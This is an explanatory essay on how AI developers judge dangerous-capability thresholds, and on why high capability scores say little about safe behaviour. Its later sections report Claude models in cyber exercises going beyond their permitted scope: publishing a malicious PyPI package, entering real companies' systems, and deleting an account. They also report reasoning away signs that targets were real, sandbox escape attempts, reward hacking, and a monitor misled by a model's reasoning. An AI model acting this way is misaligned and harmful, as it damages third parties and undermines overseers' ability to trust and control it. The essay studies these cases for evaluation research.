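Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its thresholds in words, not scores. One covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including teams that build AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, according to Machine Herald (2026).

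No benchmark measures dangerous capabilities directly, so developers choose tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do, and check whether the new model fails them.

Crossing a capability threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a set of if-then commitments: if a model reached a given level of ability, Anthropic would apply specific safeguards. Version 3.0, announced in February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not adopt alone (Anthropic, 2026). At the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursuing goals from its own public roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

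### Why failing and passing are not opposites

A test shows that a model is below a danger threshold if any model above the threshold could do the task and this model cannot, even with good tools, careful prompts and a generous budget. If the model passes, the test can no longer rule out danger. But a pass does not show that the model is above the threshold, because many harmless models may be able to do the task too.

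Real tests are noisy, so the argument is better stated in probabilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is above the threshold. The table shows how one test result should change that estimate.

| | Useful test | Saturated test |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold that pass | 98% | 98% |
| Models below the threshold that pass | 20% | 95% |
| Chance of being above, after a failure | 0.3% | 4.3% |
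| Chance of being above, after a pass | 35% | 10.3% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds before a pass by P(pass | above) / P(pass | below) to give the odds after it. For the saturated test, this factor is 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, so a pass hardly changes the odds, whatever they were. A pass is almost uninformative only when nearly every model passes, but a pass on the useful test raises the estimate considerably.

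An unchanged estimate is not reassuring. If the developer wanted the chance to be below 1% before releasing the model without extra safeguards, the useful test could have lowered the estimate enough, but the saturated one cannot. The starting estimate should also rise over time, because each new generation is more capable overall.

A failure is reassuring only if the elicitation was thorough. If poor elicitation made 30% of the models above the threshold fail the useful test, a failure would leave a 4% chance of danger instead of 0.3%. The choice of harness alone can change a result greatly. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on speeding up low-level code, the model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold one with an experimental harness. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours, so the model missed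 the 8-hour mark with the first harness and easily passed the 40-hour mark with the second.

### Anthropic's tests stop ruling danger out

Anthropic described this problem for biology in its February announcement. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". But the test results alone were not strong evidence that risks were high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

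Its tests of autonomous research had reached the same point. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), stated that most of the automated tests were saturated and that "they no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". (ASL-4 was the policy's name at the time for a higher level of safeguards.)

Two months later, the Claude Mythos Preview card described a set of research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out danger. The model beat the top human thresholds, so the set "no longer provides evidence that capabilities are short of the thresholds of interest". However, the card's table shows that on a compiler-writing task, the model passed 77.2% of the complex tests, below the 90% mark set for 40 hours of human work. Anthropic did not use that shortfall to argue that the model was safe, and stated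 that the results from this set of tasks played no part in its decision about the threshold.

A similar problem arose in September with a test of political influence campaigns. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That description is fair, but a safety policy also needs a rule for how to act on inconclusive results.

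### OpenAI's rule for cybersecurity

OpenAI's rule in this situation is to assume that the model is above the threshold. Its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max placed the model below High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* also placed the next coding model below High. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but took a precautionary approach because it could not "rule out the possibility".

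This approach reverses the burden of proof. A developer adds safeguards unless it has evidence of safety, whereas previously it could wait for evidence of danger. According to Fortune (2026), the safeguards included automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities.

A precautionary High classification can easily be mistaken for a measurement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although the system card did not claim that the model had reached that level. A count of High models will therefore include both models that demonstrated the relevant abilities and models whose abilities OpenAI could not determine.

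Anthropic's strictest decision about cyber abilities was to withhold Mythos Preview from general release, because the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real software. The decision did not depend on a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy, and Anthropic said the policy had not required it.

Precautionary safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its filters still blocked some harmless cybersecurity work. Safeguards also have to withstand attempts to get around them, and filters on customers' requests do little about risks from the developer's own use of a model. Precaution is also less persuasive to others. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking governments and competitors to act.

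### Asking staff

Developers have also surveyed people who use the models every day. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not follow up. If follow-up discussions challenge only the alarming answers, they bias the result, and the original count is more useful.

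The company placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because of its experience with the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision, talked to staff, observed their work and judged that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic conceded that, for this judgement, it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and published examples of the model's mistakes as illustration. In one, the model ran about 160 further experiments at the end of a task, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Such examples show that the model has weaknesses, but they don't show how often those weaknesses matter.

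In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because it had a small sample, coarse questions and problematic framing.

People can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. This is weak evidence of how today's much stronger models affect developers' speed, but it shows that even the direction of a self-reported effect can be wrong.

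Self-reports are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what a reported fourfold gain would mean. It could mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. But an employee who writes code four times as fast and spends most of the day on other work could sincerely report the same number.

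### Trials with human users

A trial with human users can test a threshold more directly, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked people with doctorates in biology to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using the model, and had experts judge whether the plans were feasible. Every plan had critical shortcomings, including those the model produced on its own. Experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, which shows that the task was possible and makes the failures informative.

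The automated tests made Mythos Preview look much more capable than the trial did. Anthropic reports that the model scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions that included images, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. In the trial, it had trouble judging which plans were feasible, but someone who saw only the score might have concluded that it could replace an expert.

The main weakness of these trials is that they take a long time. Anthropic ran this one on an earlier version of the model and used automated tests to argue that the final version had comparable abilities. A longer study in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The results also depend on the participants, since more skilled people might have got more out of the same model.

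### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers also face a shortage of hard tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on past trends and some information from Anthropic as well as the tests.

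Reviewers also depend on the developer for access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days to test the model and relied mainly on Anthropic's own information, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. In the model's system card, Anthropic then described METR's findings as "consistent with" its own low-risk assessment. This agreement is weak confirmation because METR's reliance on Anthropic's information meant it checked the company's reasoning more than its data.

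Companies can also control what reviewers publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's next assessment showed that broader access can come with tighter limits on publication.

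### Is AI doubling the pace of AI research?

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause.

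Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling productivity. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve 3-fold in a year, so overall progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still grew only 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which would take three years at the old rate.

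Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress requires nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the pace, it must already be making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The two figures are close, but one depends on an assumed formula and the other on self-reports, so their agreement is only modest support.

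#### The trend as a test

Anthropic looks for acceleration using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

This method has the same asymmetry as the tests it supplements. If overall progress has not accelerated, AI cannot be accelerating it much, but an acceleration could come from AI, more computing power or more staff. By April, the trend was no longer reassuring either, because Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend and Anthropic had to argue that other factors explained the jump. It still concluded that the model was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

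The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the research speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version with a less confident assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

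METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

#### METR's November assessment

METR then investigated the acceleration itself. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates of progress since October 2025 relative to the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

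| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These figures show that progress has probably sped up, but not whether its pace has exactly doubled. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The index also mostly covers well-specified tasks rather than open-ended research, and the ratio depends on the index's scale, as it does for Epoch AI's cyber index.

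*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The threshold requires AI to cause a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it.

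Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but readers have to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence.

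#### A threshold met by expectation

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

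The policy allows this because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. This wording lets Anthropic act before the acceleration is fully under way, but it also means nobody outside the company can say when the threshold was crossed. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1's contribution to research was in line with current trends, and no public test result explains why its view changed.

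### Judgement and the safer error

Critics object that judgement has replaced measurement. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that formal tests no longer revealed much and that "we're relying on vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He still agreed with the decision to release that model and thought other companies' systems were worse. The objection is to the process, because a company could approve a dangerous model using the same informal judgement, and outsiders would have no result to challenge.

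Developers reply that when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous, it is safer to act too early than too late. This reasoning is sound within limits. Safeguards are worth adding if the probability of danger multiplied by the harm they would prevent exceeds their cost. At a 10% probability, that harm must be more than ten times the cost. The harm prevented would very likely exceed that threshold for a large-scale cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the developer does not need a precise probability.

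This defence applies only when uncertainty leads to more protection, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. It does not support Anthropic's April decision to place Mythos Preview below the research threshold, which also depended on uncertain judgement but led to the less cautious conclusion. The critics' case is strongest against that decision, even though METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low.

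A developer could avoid that problem by treating every model as above the threshold until someone shows that it is below. But if no available test can show that, every new leading model will get the same label, which, like a saturated benchmark, will no longer distinguish the more dangerous models from the rest.

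## Why a high capability score does not measure safe behaviour

The capability thresholds in safety policies concern what a model can do. The harm it causes in use also depends on what it tends to do and how often its safeguards stop it. Even a perfect score on a coding or cybersecurity benchmark does not measure either of these.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Imagine that a coding agent finds a password it has no permission to use. Its capability is the chance that it would get into the protected system if it tried, and its tendency is the chance that it would try. Safeguards are the permissions, filters and monitors that may stop the attempt. In the simplest case,

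harm rate = t × c × (1 − g),

where t is the chance that the model tries, c is the chance that an unopposed attempt succeeds, and g is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, evaluators tell the model to attack and usually turn off its safeguards. This makes t close to 1 and g zero, so the score estimates c. The table shows four invented models, all with perfect scores (c = 100%).

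| Chance that the model tries | Attempts that safeguards stop | Harmful acts per million opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 100,000 |
| 10% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | none | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 10 |

The four models would get the same benchmark score, although the least safe would cause 10,000 times as much harm as the safest. Real cases are more complicated because a more capable model may also be better at getting past its safeguards.

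In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different levels of safeguards. Fable's filters block requests such as writing exploits and pass them to an older model, while approved organisations can use Mythos. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop could come from fewer false alarms or from more missed attacks. An evaluator would need to test the filters on requests already known to be harmful or harmless to find out which.

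### Security tests that reached the real internet

In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access but did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. A misconfiguration had in fact given them internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring used on released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying models could do.

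Anthropic began looking for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. A fourth turned up in August in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers all four and describes the one involving Claude Mythos 5 as the most worrying.

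Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company. It read instructions telling the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and looked for a phone number and then for cryptocurrency to pay for one before finding a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked login details that the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

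Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag in another fictional company's systems, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. It described the users as real in its written reasoning, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the test network.

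An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target elsewhere, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it identified the company as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to end the exercise, but could not because of a fault in the harness. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

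### Configuration error or misaligned behaviour?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had received false information, and realistic-looking targets are common in security exercises. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault for biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning meant interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and recklessness meant being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

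For Mythos 5, the evidence of bias is fairly strong. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but by the next step it had reasoned its way out of that conclusion.

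Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about 45% of the time, with or without those signs. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when placed immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between.

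Evidence that the company was real hardly affected how often Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the company's system, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear instructions about scope might therefore have prevented that incident. The experiments started from transcripts in which an attack was already under way or close to starting, so they do not measure how often the models would begin one.

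Anthropic calls the incidents serious, but it found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to attack something. The company is judging its own product, though it agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

A separate case makes it harder to blame everything on the open connection. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access for a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

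### What the grader would have recorded

A scoring rule that rewards only task completion would not have recorded any of this. None of the runs that Anthropic describes in detail appears to have ended with the flag captured, so the grader would have marked them as ordinary failures. A model that stopped at the first sign of a real company would also have scored zero. If the malicious package had worked as planned, Mythos 5 would have received full marks. A grader can detect such unsafe behaviour only if it also checks what the model did outside the exercise.

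Tests designed to find bad behaviour missed the problem too. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, its automated assessment rated the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated scenarios modelled on them. In one, the model could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, it could not finish an ordinary programming task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. The table compares the results with coding scores reported earlier.

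| Model | Coding score | Severely harmful act in the flag exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8%, SWE-bench Verified | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6%, SWE-bench Verified | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5%, SWE-bench Verified | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4%, repaired SWE-Bench Pro | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 99.1%, repaired SWE-Bench Pro (as Fable 5.1) | 33% | 0% |

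Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are nearly tied on coding but behave differently in the sandbox. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which the June assessment had rated as similar, had very different results in the flag exercise. A model's behaviour also varies with the situation. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during programming work but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the flag exercises, so a single behaviour score would be misleading.

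The percentages probably overstate how often such acts would occur in a fixed test, because another AI system adapted each scenario to draw out bad behaviour. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had also described the situation as at least partly fake. The scenarios were in fact simulations, and Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to real systems.

Training can change how a model tends to behave while leaving the underlying model much the same. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with some impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed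 to the model's behaviour.

In the other experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a trick instead of doing the task. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 and the other released models tested never did. A faulty coding test suite can reward such tricks during training as well as inflate a benchmark score.

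### Testing the safeguards on the same incidents

Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cybersecurity filters would have stopped each of the first three incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack, which the filters block even in an exercise. This shows that the filters are strict, but not that they can distinguish an authorised exercise from an attack on a stranger.

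Two other safeguards had less consistent results. Auto mode checks an agent's actions before they run, and an offline monitor reads the records afterwards.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | about 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | enough to flag the incident |

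The offline monitor missed the most serious case because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic showed it the record without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. In the research model's case, the monitor would probably have flagged nothing if the model had not itself written about the harm. An evaluator who tested either safeguard on only one of these incidents could have misjudged it.

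### Near-perfect safety scores

Safety tests can also have ceilings. In November 2026, Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with credentials or files outside it that could help with the task. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The fall from 39% is large, but the gap between the two newer models means little. An evaluator would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3.1% and 3.3%.

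Scores also depend heavily on what counts as failure. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what is probably the same test. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour much less often. The same model could therefore score below 80% if leaving the sandbox counts as failure, or around 97% if only what it does afterwards counts. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. This improvement comes from the safeguards around a model, so a customer who leaves them out will not get it.

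The 3.1% failure rate comes from scenarios designed to be tempting, so it does not imply 31,000 failures in a million ordinary runs. The number of failures would depend on how many runs had a similar gap in their sandbox, which the test does not measure. If one run in 10,000 had such a gap, 100 of the million runs would be affected and about three would fail, compared with about 3,100 failures if one run in ten had one.

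A model with a perfect safety score could still fail many times in real use. If a model has no failures in 1,000 independent trials, the formula for perfect scores used earlier gives a failure rate that could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. This limit applies only if real use resembles the test.

The incidents show how that condition can fail. Before them, Anthropic had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails 80% of such tasks. It would fail about 800 times in a million runs, and no number of extra trials on the existing tests would reveal this. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour, citing increased uncertainty. Its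 September system card rates the risk as "low rather than very low".

### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does in real use. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias a score in either direction. The model may behave better because it thinks someone is checking for misconduct, which makes it look safer than it is. Or it may take risks because it thinks nothing is real, as the models in the simulated flag exercises appeared to do. The PyPI incident shows that when a model is wrong about this, its actions can affect the outside world.

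A model's answers about its own behaviour can also depend on who appears to be reading them. When Anthropic interrupted copies of Mythos 5 partway through the transcript and asked about possible harm, the copies acknowledged it 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see. The difference is modest, but it is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it behaved well in a test.

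### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Some safety benchmarks largely measure capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of each model it studied on standard capability tests into one score, then calculated how closely results on various safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Among the models available at the time, many of these benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. A developer could therefore improve its safety results by training a more capable model and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing. Other benchmarks, such as those for bias and for resistance to prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training, had weak or negative correlations with capability.

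The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability scores mainly shows whether the benchmark adds information that capability scores do not already provide. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. For example, knowing more may make a model less likely to repeat a dangerous medical myth, which benefits patients whatever the cause. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures safety, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

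A general trend linking capability to safe behaviour can also hide exceptions. Among the eight Claude models in Anthropic's sandbox scenario, the newer ones generally tried to escape less often, so behaviour appeared to improve with capability. But Mythos 5, which was more capable than the models before it, tried to leave the sandbox in 59% of runs, more often than Opus 4.6, 4.7 or 4.8. Someone relying on the trend would have expected it to be one of the safer models.

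Later work treats this as a problem of reporting as well as test design. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and found no safety protocol that developers apply consistently to the leading models. It recommends reporting capability, behaviour under attack and developer disclosure separately, because a combined safety score could hide a weakness in one area behind strength in another. The paper's exploratory comparison of ten models illustrates this recommendation but does not show that separate reporting leads to better decisions.

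### When capability helps safety

More capable models can also make the world safer, especially when defenders use them to find and repair flaws. Pogorelec describes a test in which Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities its models could find. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150. However, a model may have memorised some of the published vulnerabilities in training.

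Mozilla's experience is better evidence, because its engineers were looking for unknown bugs in current code. Pogorelec quotes one of them, Brian Grinstead, as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1.

Capable models can also help supervise other models. To check for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, far more than its staff could have read. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. The review would be more convincing if Anthropic had also planted some disguised incidents and counted how many Claude caught, because one of its monitors had already accepted Mythos 5's explanation that nothing was real.
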